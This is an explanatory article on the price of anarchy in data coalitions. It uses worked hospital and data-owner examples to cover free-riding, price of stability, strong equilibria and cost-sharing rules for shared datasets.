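# The price of anarchy in data coalitions: how much selfish data owners raise the cost of obtaining data

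## What a data coalition is and what its data costs

A data coalition is a group of data owners, such as hospitals, companies, universities or private individuals, who pool their data, or models trained on it, for a shared result. Each owner decides whether to take part and how much to contribute. Each bears the cost of its own contribution while every member benefits, so owners tend to contribute less than would be best for the group. The price of anarchy, a measure from game theory, expresses the resulting loss as the group's cost at the worst selfish outcome divided by the lowest cost the group could achieve. Researchers have no single standard model of a data coalition, so the ratio depends on which choices a model gives the owners and which costs it counts.

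### Some real coalitions

The European Network for Genetic and Genomic Epidemiology (ENGAGE) searched for genes that influence conditions such as type 2 diabetes and obesity. Its website lists 24 research organisations and two companies as partners, and €12 million in European Commission funding for five years from January 2008. Many gene variants change the risk of a common disease only slightly, and a single study seldom has enough participants to tell such an effect from chance. By combining their datasets, the partners found variants "undetectable in individual studies", according to ENGAGE's *Final Report Summary*.

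According to ENGAGE's final report, the partners had access to cohorts totalling 600,000 people, and genome-wide scans existed for a little over 100,000 of them. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the coalition's size when it says that ENGAGE pooled the genomic data of over 600,000 people. Turning a person's blood sample into data that a statistician can use costs money.

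The Higher Education Data Sharing Consortium (HEDS) is a group of private American colleges. Wabash College, which hosts it, counted 135 members at the end of 2010. A college that runs one of the consortium's surveys receives a report comparing its results with those of all the other participants, a comparison it could not make with its own data alone.

A more recent case is the Cancer AI Alliance, whose members are four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) and Johns Hopkins. Their combined data covers over a million patients, according to Dana-Farber. No patient record leaves its home institution because the centres use federated learning, in which each owner trains a model on its own data and sends out only a summary of the result. A central system merges the summaries into one shared model.

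### What an owner decides

An owner may decide whether to join the coalition, how much data to supply, and how much random noise to add to the data before anyone else sees it. Most models include only one or two of these choices and fix the rest.

A firm may not want to join a data coalition if the other members are its competitors. In one model in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023), each firm decides whether to join, and those that join share their data with one another. A firm always wants to join a coalition that holds more data than it does. So any firms that stay out of a stable coalition are the ones with the most data, since they would give the most to their rivals and gain the least in return.

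Even a college taking part in a survey can choose how much data to contribute. For its 2021–22 survey on diversity and equity, HEDS (2021) charged members a base fee of $500, which covered the first 1,000 completed responses, and $1 for each response after that. A college with 1,800 responses would pay $1,300. It could instead ask the consortium to stop accepting responses at 1,000 and pay $500, which would leave the other colleges with 800 fewer responses for comparison.

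A hospital can protect privacy by adding random noise to each value before sharing it, so that nobody can read off the true value with confidence. Differential privacy is the usual measure of how strong this protection is. The noise also makes the result less accurate for everybody in the coalition.

### Why pooling helps, and why each record helps less

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to know the average recovery time after a certain operation. Recovery times have a standard deviation of 60 hours, so the variance σ², which is the square of the standard deviation, is 3,600. If the hospitals average n independent records, the variance of their estimate is σ²/n, because the sum of the records has variance nσ² and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². With 60 records, the variance of the estimate is 60, which means a typical error of just under eight hours.

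Adding one record to n records lowers the variance by σ²/n − σ²/(n+1), which equals σ²/(n(n+1)). So the second record lowers it by 1,800, and the 61st lowers it by slightly less than 1. The hospitals need four times as many records to halve the typical error.

In the model of Bassily and colleagues, each owner holds one record and picks a privacy level ε, where a smaller ε means more noise. If s owners join, the variance of their average is σ²/s + (2/s²)·Σ(1/ε²), where the sum is over the members and the second term comes from the noise. If everyone picks the same ε, the second term becomes 2/(sε²), so a larger coalition reduces the error from noise as well as the error from natural variation between people.

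The same flattening occurs in machine learning. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, approximate a model's accuracy after training on m records by a − 2√(k/m), where a is the best accuracy attainable and k measures how hard the task is. They also allow for a minimum amount of data, below which the data has no value and above which diminishing returns set in. Ten records of driving, for example, are worth nothing to a company building a self-driving car, because a model trained on them could never pass a safety test.

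Both formulas assume the records are interchangeable, which Karimireddy and colleagues call a significant limitation. A hospital whose patients are unlike those of the other hospitals may contribute more than σ²/n implies, or may pull the average away from the figure the others want.

Measured gains can still be large. Five drug companies used federated learning to train OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. After this training, it placed the small molecule correctly in 46.8% of cases, up from 28.9%, according to *AlphaFold is running out of data* by Apheris, which supplied the platform. That gain reflects the value of all the private data together. A single company deciding whether to join cares about the gain over training on its own structures, which may be much smaller.

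### What contributing costs

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that each owner has a constant cost c per record, so m records cost cm. This cost can represent the hours spent labelling, payments to crowd workers, or the risk of a privacy loss. For self-driving cars, it also includes driving the car to collect the data.

Much of the expense does not grow with the number of records. ENGAGE's cohorts had recorded people's health with different questionnaires, clinical protocols and equipment, and the partners had to map the data onto shared vocabularies. Even counting usable samples was hard, because the consortium's data sat in 39 cohorts at 18 organisations. *Harmonising and linking biomedical and clinical data across disparate data archives* gives the need to do this quickly as the main motive for the work, for instance to find out how many DNA samples came with both a diabetes record and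 a glucose measurement.

Computing is another such cost. The Cancer AI Alliance had $40 million in funding, according to MSK, and its members spent a year building the platform before they began testing eight research projects on it (Fred Hutch, 2026).

Legal and ethical requirements also make data harder to share. Researchers who want to release genetic data publicly may be restricted by their local ethics board, or may have to ask participants for consent again. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* presents the closed consortium as a way around some of these difficulties, but adds that large consortia often have no dedicated money for the extra analysis. At HEDS, a college that insists on its own contract may have to pay $500 for a lawyer to read it.

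### Four costs to keep apart

"The cost of the data" can mean at least four things, which the example of the three hospitals can illustrate. Suppose that a record costs hospital A €1 to produce, B €2 and C €3. Each hospital also loses €1 for every unit of variance in the shared estimate, because errors in the estimate lead it to misjudge how many beds and staff it needs. Each supplies 20 records, so the pool holds 60 and the variance is 60. A research funder also wants the data and pays a flat €3.50 per record, which is enough to interest all three.

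| Hospital | Records | Procurement cost | Payment received | Error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | €20 | €70 | €60 |
| B | 20 | €40 | €70 | €60 |
| C | 20 | €60 | €70 | €60 |
| Total | 60 | €120 | €210 | €180 |

The procurement cost, €120, is the value of the real resources used to provide the data. The buyer's bill is the €210 that the funder pays. Most of the €90 difference goes to A, whose records are cheap. The error cost is what each hospital loses because the estimate is inaccurate, here €60. The social cost, €300, is the procurement cost plus everyone's error cost. It excludes payments because a payment moves money from one party to another without using up anybody's work or privacy. If the funder negotiated the price down to €3, its bill would fall by €30 and the social cost would stay the same.

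### Best responses, equilibrium and free-riding

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which several players each make a choice and each player's cost depends on everyone's choices. A best response is the choice that minimises a player's own cost, given the other players' choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is playing a best response, so no player can lower their cost by changing only their own choice. There may still be another outcome that all the players would prefer.

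Without the funder, each hospital chooses how many records to supply. If each supplies 20, C can do better by supplying nothing. It saves €60, while the variance rises from 60 to 90, which costs it only €30. Once C stops, Hospital A, which pays just €1 per record, finds it worthwhile to bring the pool back up to 60 records. At that size, one record more or less changes the variance by about 1, so B, which pays €2 per record, is better off cutting back. A replaces the records B withdraws, until A supplies all 60 and the others none. This is a Nash equilibrium. A 61st record would cost A €1 and save it only 98 cents, and B and C would pay more for the same saving.

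B and C are free-riding, meaning they contribute less because they already benefit from what others contribute. Free-riding is more tempting with data than with most goods. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that data costs almost nothing to copy and that many parties can use it at once. A's records are therefore as useful to B and C as they are to A.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. If every member receives a model trained on all the pooled data, then in equilibrium only the owner with the lowest cost per record collects any data, and it collects exactly as much as it would alone. They conclude that if a law required makers of self-driving cars to share their data, the companies would collect less, until each had about as much to work with as before. If a problem is too expensive for any single owner to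 attempt, such a coalition collects no data, even though pooling would help most in that case.

The result is less extreme when each owner has a limited amount of data. *Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning* (2022) gives an example with 20 participants, each with a maximum contribution. The cheapest source can no longer supply enough data for everyone, so four participants contribute, but the other 16 still contribute nothing.

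These theorems and simulations apply to coalitions whose data owners care only about their own costs and all receive the full result, whatever they contribute. In HEDS, however, a college buys the comparison report as part of running the survey, so it cannot get its own report without collecting data.

Owners can also hold back by adding noise. Bassily and colleagues give an example with three owners who have identical privacy costs and a σ² of 1. When the owners choose their own noise, the social cost is 6.72. When a planner chooses it for them, they add less, and the social cost is 5.95. The example fixes the membership in advance. If the owners were free to leave, all three would, because an owner working alone in the same model bears a cost of only 1, for a total of 3.

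For the three hospitals, the equilibrium has a social cost of €240: €60 for A's records and €180 in errors. The lowest achievable social cost is about €208, when A supplies about 104 records. A will not supply that many unprompted, because its own cost would rise from €120 to nearly €139 while only B and C would benefit. Selfish choice raises the social cost by about 15%, but it lowers the procurement cost from €104 to €60 because the hospitals buy less data and accept a worse estimate. Procurement costs can be compared fairly only under an accuracy target, a fixed level of accuracy that the pooled data must reach, because without one selfishness appears to save money.

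## How the price of anarchy is defined

For the three hospitals in the earlier example, the price of anarchy is €240 divided by €208, or about 1.15. It is easy to calculate because the hospitals have only one equilibrium and the costs to count are already fixed. Many games have several equilibria, and a data coalition has several kinds of cost, so a definition must specify which equilibria and which costs to use in the ratio.

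### The worst equilibrium and the best

Let s stand for a list of every owner's choice, C(s) for the group's cost when the owners make those choices, and E for the set of equilibria. Then:

- price of anarchy = (highest C(s) among the equilibria in E) ÷ (lowest C(s) among all possible s)
- price of stability = (lowest C(s) among the equilibria in E) ÷ (lowest C(s) among all possible s)

The denominator in both ratios is the lowest cost a planner could achieve by dictating everybody's choices. Neither ratio can be less than 1, and the price of stability never exceeds the price of anarchy.

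In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) introduced the first ratio to measure how much performance a network such as the Internet loses because its users act without a central authority. Computer scientists already studied what an algorithm loses when it lacks information or computing power, and they wanted to do the same for a lack of coordination. Their ratio compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum. Earlier work had used the best equilibrium, but steering everyone to it would already be a form of coordination. They called their measure the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou coined "price of anarchy" in 2001, as Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009) note in *Strong price of anarchy*, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) used the new name in the journal version of *Worst-case equilibria*.

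In their simplest example, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and the group's cost is the load on the busier link. A planner would give each user a separate link, for a cost of 1. If each user picks a link by tossing a coin, they choose the same link half the time, and the expected cost is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. This is an equilibrium because each user is equally likely to be on either link, so neither can reduce the chance of sharing by choosing differently. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that the ratio for two identical links never exceeds 3/2, however many users there are. Many price-of-anarchy theorems likewise give an upper bound that holds for every game in some class. The bound is tight if games in the class reach it or come arbitrarily close.

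The price of stability suits a group with a coordinator who can propose a solution. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) point out in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* that a protocol often proposes a solution to network users, and each user can accept it or defect. The protocol's designer will want to propose the cheapest solution from which nobody defects. The coordinating office of a research consortium is in much the same position when it circulates a contribution plan. For a group of firms with no coordinator, the price of anarchy is the safer measure.

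### Three owners and a target of 100 records

Suppose that owners X, Y and Z can supply data at €1, €2 and €5 per record, respectively. They need 100 records in total, and extra records are useless. Each owner values reaching this target at more than €500, say €600.

Any split that adds up to exactly 100 records is an equilibrium. An owner who supplied fewer would save at most €500 but lose €600, because the whole group would miss the target, and an owner who supplied more would pay for records that nobody needs. No other total is an equilibrium. If the total is below 100, any owner would rather make up the shortfall, which costs at most €500, than go without the €600. If the total is above 100, any contributor would save money by supplying fewer.

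The procurement cost therefore ranges from €100, if X supplies everything, to €500, if Z does. The price of anarchy is 5 and the price of stability is 1.

In games of this kind, the price of anarchy is the highest unit cost divided by the lowest, as long as the target is worth enough to every owner. If Z's records cost €50 each and the target were worth €6,000, the ratio would be 50, so no single number bounds the ratio for all such games. If all three owners had the same unit cost, it would be 1. Unlike the hospitals, which collected too little data, these owners always collect the right amount, but the owner that collects it may not be the one with the lowest unit cost.

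### Letting owners move together

X, Y and Z might be able to fix a bad outcome by talking to one another. Andelman and colleagues study games in which players can do this. They use the strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959. It is an outcome from which no group of players can make a joint change that leaves every member better off. The strong price of anarchy is the cost of the worst strong equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost. A group may consist of one player, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, and the strong price of anarchy is never higher than the ordinary one. Most games have no strong equilibrium, so their strong price of anarchy is undefined.

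Allowing owners to move jointly can greatly lower the price of anarchy. Suppose two owners each have a model to train, and there are two machines. Each job takes one hour on the machine that suits it and 100 hours on the other, and each owner is using the wrong one. An owner who switched alone would have to share a machine with the other's 100-hour job and wait 101 hours, so neither moves. If they swap, both finish in an hour. The price of anarchy in this example is at least 100, and it grows without limit as jobs take longer on the wrong machine. Andelman and colleagues show that the strong price of anarchy for two machines, however, is at most 2.

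In the three-owner game, no group of owners can all gain by jointly changing how much they supply. For all of them to gain, each would have to supply fewer records than before, and the total would then fall below the target of 100. If Z supplies all 100 records, for example, Z would prefer to stop, but X or Y would then have to start, and both currently have no costs. Every split is therefore a strong equilibrium, and the strong price of anarchy is also 5.

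The owners have no way to pay each other. If Z gives X €300 to supply the 100 records, X makes a profit of €200 and Z saves €200. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, describe a form of stability that allows for such payments. It assumes that a group will move whenever doing so improves its members' total, even if some of them would need compensation. Any outcome stable in this sense must be optimal, since otherwise all the players would move together. In the three-owner game, only the outcome in which X supplies everything is stable in this sense. Other games may have no such outcome, and Bachrach and colleagues note that one can exist only if the price of stability is 1.

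### Which cost goes into the ratio

The outcomes in which X or Z supplies everything can give very different ratios, depending on what one measures.

| Measure | X supplies all | Z supplies all | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement cost | €100 | €500 | 5 |
| Social cost, if remaining errors cost each owner €50 | €250 | €650 | 2.6 |
| Buyer's bill, at a flat €5 per record | €500 | €500 | 1 |
| Procurement cost plus a €10,000 platform | €10,100 | €10,500 | 1.04 |
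| Welfare, if the target is worth €600 to each owner | €1,700 | €1,300 | 1.31 |

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) use procurement cost as their measure in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*. This is a fair measure because every equilibrium meets the same target. Each owner in their model wants a high probability that its error rate on its own kind of data is below some threshold, and tries to label as little data as possible to achieve this. The planner looks for the contributions that satisfy every owner at the lowest total cost.

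Social cost also includes the error cost, which in the three-owner game is the same in every equilibrium and so only moves the ratio closer to 1. Without a target, as with the hospitals, the error cost varies across outcomes and can account for most of the loss. In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) count only the error cost. Their owners already hold their data and choose only whom to train a model with, so the group's cost is the sum of the owners' errors, each weighted by that owner's sample count. They note that other definitions of societal cost could produce different bounds.

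The buyer's bill can fail to reflect the loss at all. A funder who buys exactly 100 records at €5 each pays €500 whoever supplies them, even though the real cost varies fivefold depending on the supplier. This price would also change the game, since X would earn €4 on each record and want to supply them all. If the funder instead reimbursed each owner's exact costs, as Procaccia and colleagues propose, the bill would equal the procurement cost.

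### Fixed costs and welfare

The platform in the table costs €10,000 whoever supplies the records. Adding a fixed cost K to every outcome leaves the differences between outcomes unchanged but moves the ratio towards 1. If the lowest cost was C* and the ratio was r, the new ratio is 1 + (r − 1) × C*/(C* + K). With r = 5, C* = €100 and K = €10,000, the new ratio is about 1.04, although the owners still waste €400 in the worst case. An analyst can make almost any coalition look efficient by including a large expense that selfishness does not affect.

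Many papers measure welfare, the value of the result minus the cost of producing it. Because more welfare is better, they divide the optimum by the worst equilibrium. In the three-owner game, the target is worth €1,800 to the group, so welfare is €1,700 at best and €1,300 in the worst equilibrium, a ratio of 1.31. If the target were worth €18,000 to the group, the welfare ratio would be 1.02, but the cost ratio would still be 5.

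A small cost ratio can also accompany a large welfare ratio. For example, a dataset worth €101 to a coalition might cost €90 to assemble in the best case and €100 in the worst equilibrium. The cost ratio would be only 1.11, but welfare would fall from €11 to €1. Converting one ratio into the other requires knowing how large the data's value is relative to its cost, which a bound on either ratio does not provide. This is true even when the same outcome is optimal on both measures, as in the model of Procaccia and colleagues.

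*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) gives an example in which adding a constant to welfare hides how much of it is lost. With the simplest numbers that fit, there are four owners in two well-matched pairs. Each owner gains 2 from being in a coalition with its partner and loses 1 for each member of the other pair in the same coalition. If the pairs stay separate, total welfare is 8. If all four owners form one coalition, each gains 2 and loses 2, so total welfare is zero. This arrangement is still stable, because no owner can do better by leaving to work alone. A standard score for clustering problems gives credit for keeping good matches together and bad matches apart. It equals half the welfare plus a constant, which is 4 here. The separate pairs score 8 and the single coalition scores 4, so the single coalition seems to achieve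 half of what is possible.

Differences do not have this problem. The €400 that X, Y and Z can waste is the same whether it is counted as extra cost or as lost welfare, and a fixed cost does not change it. Some of Hasan's guarantees therefore bound a difference. One is that the best stable grouping falls short of the optimum by at most the surplus the coordinator would keep at the optimum.

### Which outcomes count as equilibria

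Enlarging the set E never lowers the price of anarchy and never raises the price of stability, because the worst and best outcomes are then picked from a larger set. Letting players randomise can enlarge E by adding mixed equilibria, in which at least one player chooses at random, to the pure equilibria, in which every player makes a definite choice. If only pure equilibria count, the two-link network has a price of anarchy of 1, since two users on the same link would never both stay there. The figure of 3/2 comes from the mixed equilibrium in which each user tosses a coin to choose a link.

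Randomising also makes matters worse for X, Y and Z. Suppose X supplies all 100 records with probability 1/6, Z does so with probability 5/6, and Y supplies nothing. X can pay €100 or take a 1/6 chance of losing €600, which also costs €100 on average, so X is indifferent. Z is indifferent too, because a 5/6 chance of losing €600 costs the same on average as paying €500. Y faces a 5/36 chance that nobody supplies anything, an expected loss of €83, and would have to pay €200 to remove it. This is therefore an equilibrium. The expected social cost, including the loss when the group misses the target, is €683, so the price of anarchy is at least 6.8. Perversely, the owner with the most expensive records supplies them most often, because in a mixed equilibrium each player's probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent.

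Excluding such behaviour can leave a game with no equilibrium to measure, although the behaviour may seem an odd prediction for hospitals or companies. Procaccia and colleagues construct a game in which three owners need different data. A record from owner 2 meets the needs of owners 2 and 1, a record from owner 3 meets those of 3 and 2, and a record from owner 1 meets those of 1 and 3. If only owner 2 contributes, owner 3 lacks the data it needs and starts contributing. Owner 2 can then stop, which leaves owner 1 without the data it needs. Owner 1 starts contributing, owner 3 stops, owner 2 has to start again, and the cycle repeats. The game has no pure equilibrium, so its price of anarchy over pure equilibria is undefined. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a mixed equilibrium always exists in their model.

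When owners choose whom to work with, E is a set of groupings that are stable under some rule about who may move. Donahue and Kleinberg use a common rule under which an owner can join another coalition only if none of its members objects. Hasan shows that every grouping that is stable when newcomers need no permission is also stable when they do. Requiring permission can therefore make the worst stable grouping worse but never better.

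### When nobody contributes

In some models, it is an equilibrium for everyone to contribute no data. *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) studies people who add noise to their data before an analyst uses it to fit a linear model. Each person's cost is the loss of privacy plus the error in the fitted model. Fitting a straight line takes at least two points, so if nobody else contributes, the error cost is infinite whatever one person does. Contributing nothing is then a best response, and because this equilibrium has infinite cost, the price of anarchy is infinite.

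Ioannidis and Loiseau call such equilibria trivial and set them aside. Exactly one equilibrium remains, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal. They suggest that either of two changes to the game would justify the exclusion, capping how much noise anyone may add or including a few participants who always contribute and whose data is enough to fit the model.

Procaccia and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every owner could reach the target alone and would find it worth the cost, so an outcome in which someone misses the target cannot be a pure equilibrium. X, Y and Z each value the target at €600, which has the same effect. If they each valued it at only €80, nobody would pay for 100 records alone, since even X would have to spend €100. It would then be an equilibrium for all three to contribute nothing, although together they value the target at €240.

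The price of anarchy in that case is infinite if missing the target counts as an infinite cost, and 2.4 if it counts as the €240 that the owners forgo. In the best equilibrium, X supplies 80 records and Y supplies 20, at a cost of €120, so the price of stability is 1.2 either way.

Whether to exclude the empty outcome depends on the coalition. The choice matters little in practice if data is already flowing in, but the empty outcome may be the most likely way to fail for a coalition that has yet to start and whose task is too expensive for any single owner. In the three-owner game, though, the owners could escape it just by agreeing to act together, without any payments. If X supplied 70 records and Y supplied 30, they would spend €70 and €60 respectively on something worth €80 to each, and Z would get it free.

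## Splitting the fixed cost of a shared dataset

A licence to a commercial dataset may cost the same whether one hospital uses it or ten. If the hospitals split the price equally, each pays less as more join, so they have a reason to buy together. They may still all end up with the wrong vendor, or drop out of a joint purchase one at a time until no one is left.

### From network links to data sources

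The standard model of this situation comes from research on networks. Anshelevich and colleagues studied users who each need a path between two points. Every link, or "edge", has a fixed cost, which is split equally among the users whose paths include it. Their main bound also holds without a network, when each player picks a set of items from a list. For data, an edge represents a data source or a licence, and a path represents a bundle of sources that meets an owner's needs. A hospital might need either one national registry, or two regional registries and a table that links them.

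Let c_r be the fixed price of source r and x_r the number of owners who use it. Each owner chooses one of the bundles that meet its needs and pays c_r/x_r for every source r in the bundle. The users of a source together pay its full price, so the group's cost is the total price of the sources that anyone uses. This total is a procurement cost if c_r is the real expense of producing the dataset, such as cleaning it. If c_r is a vendor's asking price, the total is a bill, which may include the vendor's profit.

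### Ten buyers at the dear vendor

Suppose ten owners need the same data, and two vendors sell it, one for €10,000 and the other for €100,000. If all ten split the expensive vendor's price, each pays €10,000. An owner that switched alone would pay the cheap vendor's full price, also €10,000, so no owner gains by switching. This is an equilibrium with a total cost of €100,000, while the lowest achievable cost is €10,000, so the price of anarchy is at least 10. By the same argument, the ratio is n with n owners and prices of n and 1.

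The owners in this example are indifferent between staying and leaving, but the result doesn't depend on that. If the more expensive vendor charged €99,000, each owner would pay €9,900 and strictly prefer to stay.

With n owners, the ratio can't exceed n in any game of this kind. The cheapest plan for the whole group has total cost C*. Any owner could switch to its own bundle in that plan and pay at most C*, even if it paid for every source in the bundle alone. In an equilibrium no owner can save by switching, so each pays at most C*, and all n together pay at most n × C*.

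In the earlier game between X, Y and Z, the ratio could be as large as the gap between their unit costs. Here the number of owners limits the ratio, no matter how overpriced a vendor is. If the expensive vendor raised its price to €200,000, each owner's share would be €20,000 and all of them would want to leave.

### Why a much better equilibrium exists

All ten owners using the cheap vendor is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability in this example is 1. It can be higher when owners have different alternatives, but Anshelevich and colleagues prove that with n owners it never exceeds the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This bound grows slowly, from about 2.93 for 10 owners to about 5.19 for 100.

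The proof uses a potential function, a single number that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes its choice. Rosenthal had earlier used such functions to prove that a broad class of games always has a pure equilibrium. For equal splitting, the function is

Φ = Σ c_r × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x_r),

where the sum is over the sources in use. One way to read it is as the total the owners would have paid if they had arrived at each source one by one, the first paying the full price, the second half of it, the third a third, and so on.

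An owner that leaves a source with x users stops paying c/x, and Φ also falls by c/x because the last term in that source's bracket disappears. If the owner then joins a source that already has y users, it pays c/(y + 1), and Φ rises by the same amount. The move also changes what other owners pay, but Φ does not include those changes.

Each source in use adds c_r to the group's cost, C. It adds at least c_r to Φ, because the bracket starts with 1, and at most c_r × H_n, because no source has more than n users. Adding these up over all sources in use gives C ≤ Φ ≤ H_n × C for every outcome.

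If the owners start from the cheapest plan and take turns switching whenever a switch saves them money, every switch lowers Φ. There are only finitely many outcomes, so the switching must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. The cost there is at most Φ, which is no higher than it was at the start, when it was at most H_n × C*. Therefore, at least one equilibrium costs no more than H_n times the optimum.

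Anshelevich and colleagues show that the bound still holds with some complications that real licences have. The price can rise with the number of users, as long as each extra user adds no more to it than the one before, as with a volume discount. Each owner can also have a private cost that depends on the bundle it picks, such as the cost of fitting the data into its own systems.

### Four owners who leave one at a time

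An example by Anshelevich and colleagues shows that the bound is tight. Owner i has a private option that costs 1/i, and all the owners can share a joint licence that costs slightly more than 1. With four owners and a unit of €12,000, the private options cost €12,000, €6,000, €4,000 and €3,000, and the joint licence costs, say, €12,100.

A planner would buy the joint licence for everyone, at €3,025 each. Owner 4 can save €25 by using its private option instead, but this raises everyone else's share.

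| Owners sharing the licence | Share each pays | Next to leave | Cost of its private option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €3,025 | Owner 4 | €3,000 |
| 3 | €4,033 | Owner 3 | €4,000 |
| 2 | €6,050 | Owner 2 | €6,000 |
| 1 | €12,100 | Owner 1 | €12,000 |

The owners pay €25,000 in total, about 2.07 times the optimum. This is the only equilibrium, because in any group sharing the licence, the member with the cheapest private option would pay less by leaving. As the price of the licence falls towards €12,000, the ratio approaches H_4 = 25/12, or about 2.08.

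The four owners who leave save €25, €33, €50 and €100, a total of €208. Φ falls by the same €208, from €25,208 to €25,000, while the group's cost rises by €12,900.

An owner's private option could also be to go without the data, at a cost equal to the value of the abandoned project. In that case, the four owners would abandon projects worth a total of €25,000 to them, even though a €12,100 licence would have served all four.

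Later papers lowered the bound for networks whose links work in both directions. *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (Li, 2008) lowered it for users who all want to reach the same point. *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design with Fair Cost* (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2013) proves that if there is also a user at every point of the network, the price of stability stays below a fixed constant however many users there are. These improvements could matter to hospitals that build shared data links. They do not help owners who choose between datasets, because the example with four owners needs only a choice between a private source and a joint one.

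Following the proof, a coordinator could start with the cheapest plan, let owners switch their choices one at a time until none wants to, and propose the resulting plan. This may be impractical with many owners and sources. Anshelevich and colleagues construct games in which the number of switches grows exponentially with the number of players, and they prove that deciding whether an equilibrium below a given cost exists is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known.

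### When owners can move together

If the ten owners at the expensive vendor agreed to switch together, each would pay €1,000 instead of €10,000. Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007), in *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games*, analysed the strong equilibria of these games, which are outcomes where no group of players can all gain by switching together. When all the players need the same thing, a strong equilibrium always exists and is always optimal.

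When needs differ, joint moves reduce the worst case from n to H_n. If all n owners in a strong equilibrium considered moving together to the cheapest plan, at least one would not gain, so that owner already pays no more than its share of that plan. If the other n − 1 owners then considered the same move without it, at least one of them would not gain, so that owner pays no more than its share would be if only those n − 1 used the plan. Repeating this until no owners are left gives a limit on what each one pays. For a source of cost c that m owners use in the cheapest plan, these limits add up to c/m + c/(m − 1) + … + c, which is c × H_m. The total over all sources is the potential of the cheapest plan, which is at most H_n × C*.

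Owners can't always do better than this by talking to each other, as the example of the four owners shows. Once they have split up, owner 4 will not return to pay €3,025, owner 3 will not pay a third of the price, and owner 2 will not pay half. Under equal splitting, no group can return to buying jointly in a way that benefits all its members.

Coordination helps less when only smaller groups of owners can move together. If groups are limited to k owners, Epstein and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most (n/k) × H_k, and that it can be as high as n/k or H_n, whichever is larger. With ten owners who can coordinate only in pairs, the worst-case ratio is between 5 and 7.5. With groups of up to five, it is between 2.93 and 4.57.

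These figures apply only if a strong equilibrium exists, and Epstein and colleagues give examples where none does. In a data version of one example, hospital P must have an imaging dataset and hospital Q a genetic dataset, each costing 3. P also needs some genetic data. It can buy a small set of its own for 2, or pay half the price of Q's dataset plus 1 to convert it, a total of 2.5. Q has the same choice about imaging data. Each hospital prefers the small set, so each pays 5. If they shared both datasets, each would pay only 4, so they would gain by switching together. But either could then save another 0.5 by going back to the small set, so the sharing would not last.

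### Negotiating the bill

Under equal splitting, owner 4 leaves to save €25, although the others would have paid that much to keep it in the group. Suppose instead that each owner offers any amount towards each source, and the group buys a source if the offers cover its price. The four owners could then pay €6,000, €3,000, €2,000 and €1,100 for the joint licence. Nobody would leave, because each pays less than its private option costs, and nobody could offer less without losing the licence.

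Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues studied this negotiated version in *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents*. Once the group has bought a link, anyone may use it, including users who paid nothing. If every user wants to connect to the same point, as in the example with four owners, at least one equilibrium is optimal. The worst equilibrium can still cost n times the optimum, since each of the ten owners may be offering €10,000 to the expensive vendor. Joint moves remove this danger too, as Epstein and colleagues prove that every strong equilibrium in these common-point games is optimal. Some of these games, however, have no strong equilibrium.

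Negotiation can also fail when owners have different needs. Suppose four tables, A, B, C and D, cost €1 each. One owner needs either A and B or C and D, and the other needs either B and C or A and D. The cheapest plan buys three tables, say A, B and C. Only the first owner uses A and only the second uses C, so each pays for its own, and they have to share the cost of B. But if the first owner pays anything towards B, it would do better to buy only D and use it with C, which the second owner has already paid for. Likewise, if the second owner pays anything towards B, it would do better to buy only D and use it with A. The same problem arises whichever three tables they buy, so there is no pure equilibrium.

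In other games of this type, an equilibrium exists but even the best one costs nearly n times the optimum. Equal splitting, by contrast, guarantees an equilibrium that costs at most H_n times the optimum. But negotiation sometimes does better than equal splitting. *Equilibrium Inefficiency in Resource Buying Games with Load-Dependent Costs* (Georgoulaki, Kollias and Tamir, 2020) describes a scheduling game in which negotiation reduces the price of anarchy from the order of √n to 2.

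*Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (Hoefer, 2010) connects strong equilibria under negotiation to the core, an older idea from economics. A division of the bill is in the core if no group of owners pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. A coordinator who wants a negotiated deal to last can check whether a proposed division meets this condition.

### Other ways to divide the bill

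Anshelevich and colleagues show that splitting the price in proportion to size can make even the best equilibrium much worse. Suppose a joint licence costs €10,000, each of four hospitals has a private option at €5,000, and their sizes are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The largest would pay 8/15 of the joint price, about €5,333, so it leaves. The next largest would then pay 4/7, about €5,714, so it leaves too. Eventually all four buy privately, for a total of €20,000, twice the optimum. With ten hospitals whose sizes keep doubling, the total is five times the optimum, whereas equal splitting guarantees an equilibrium that costs at most 2.93 times the optimum. Under proportional splitting, a pure equilibrium may not exist at all when there are three or more owners of different sizes.

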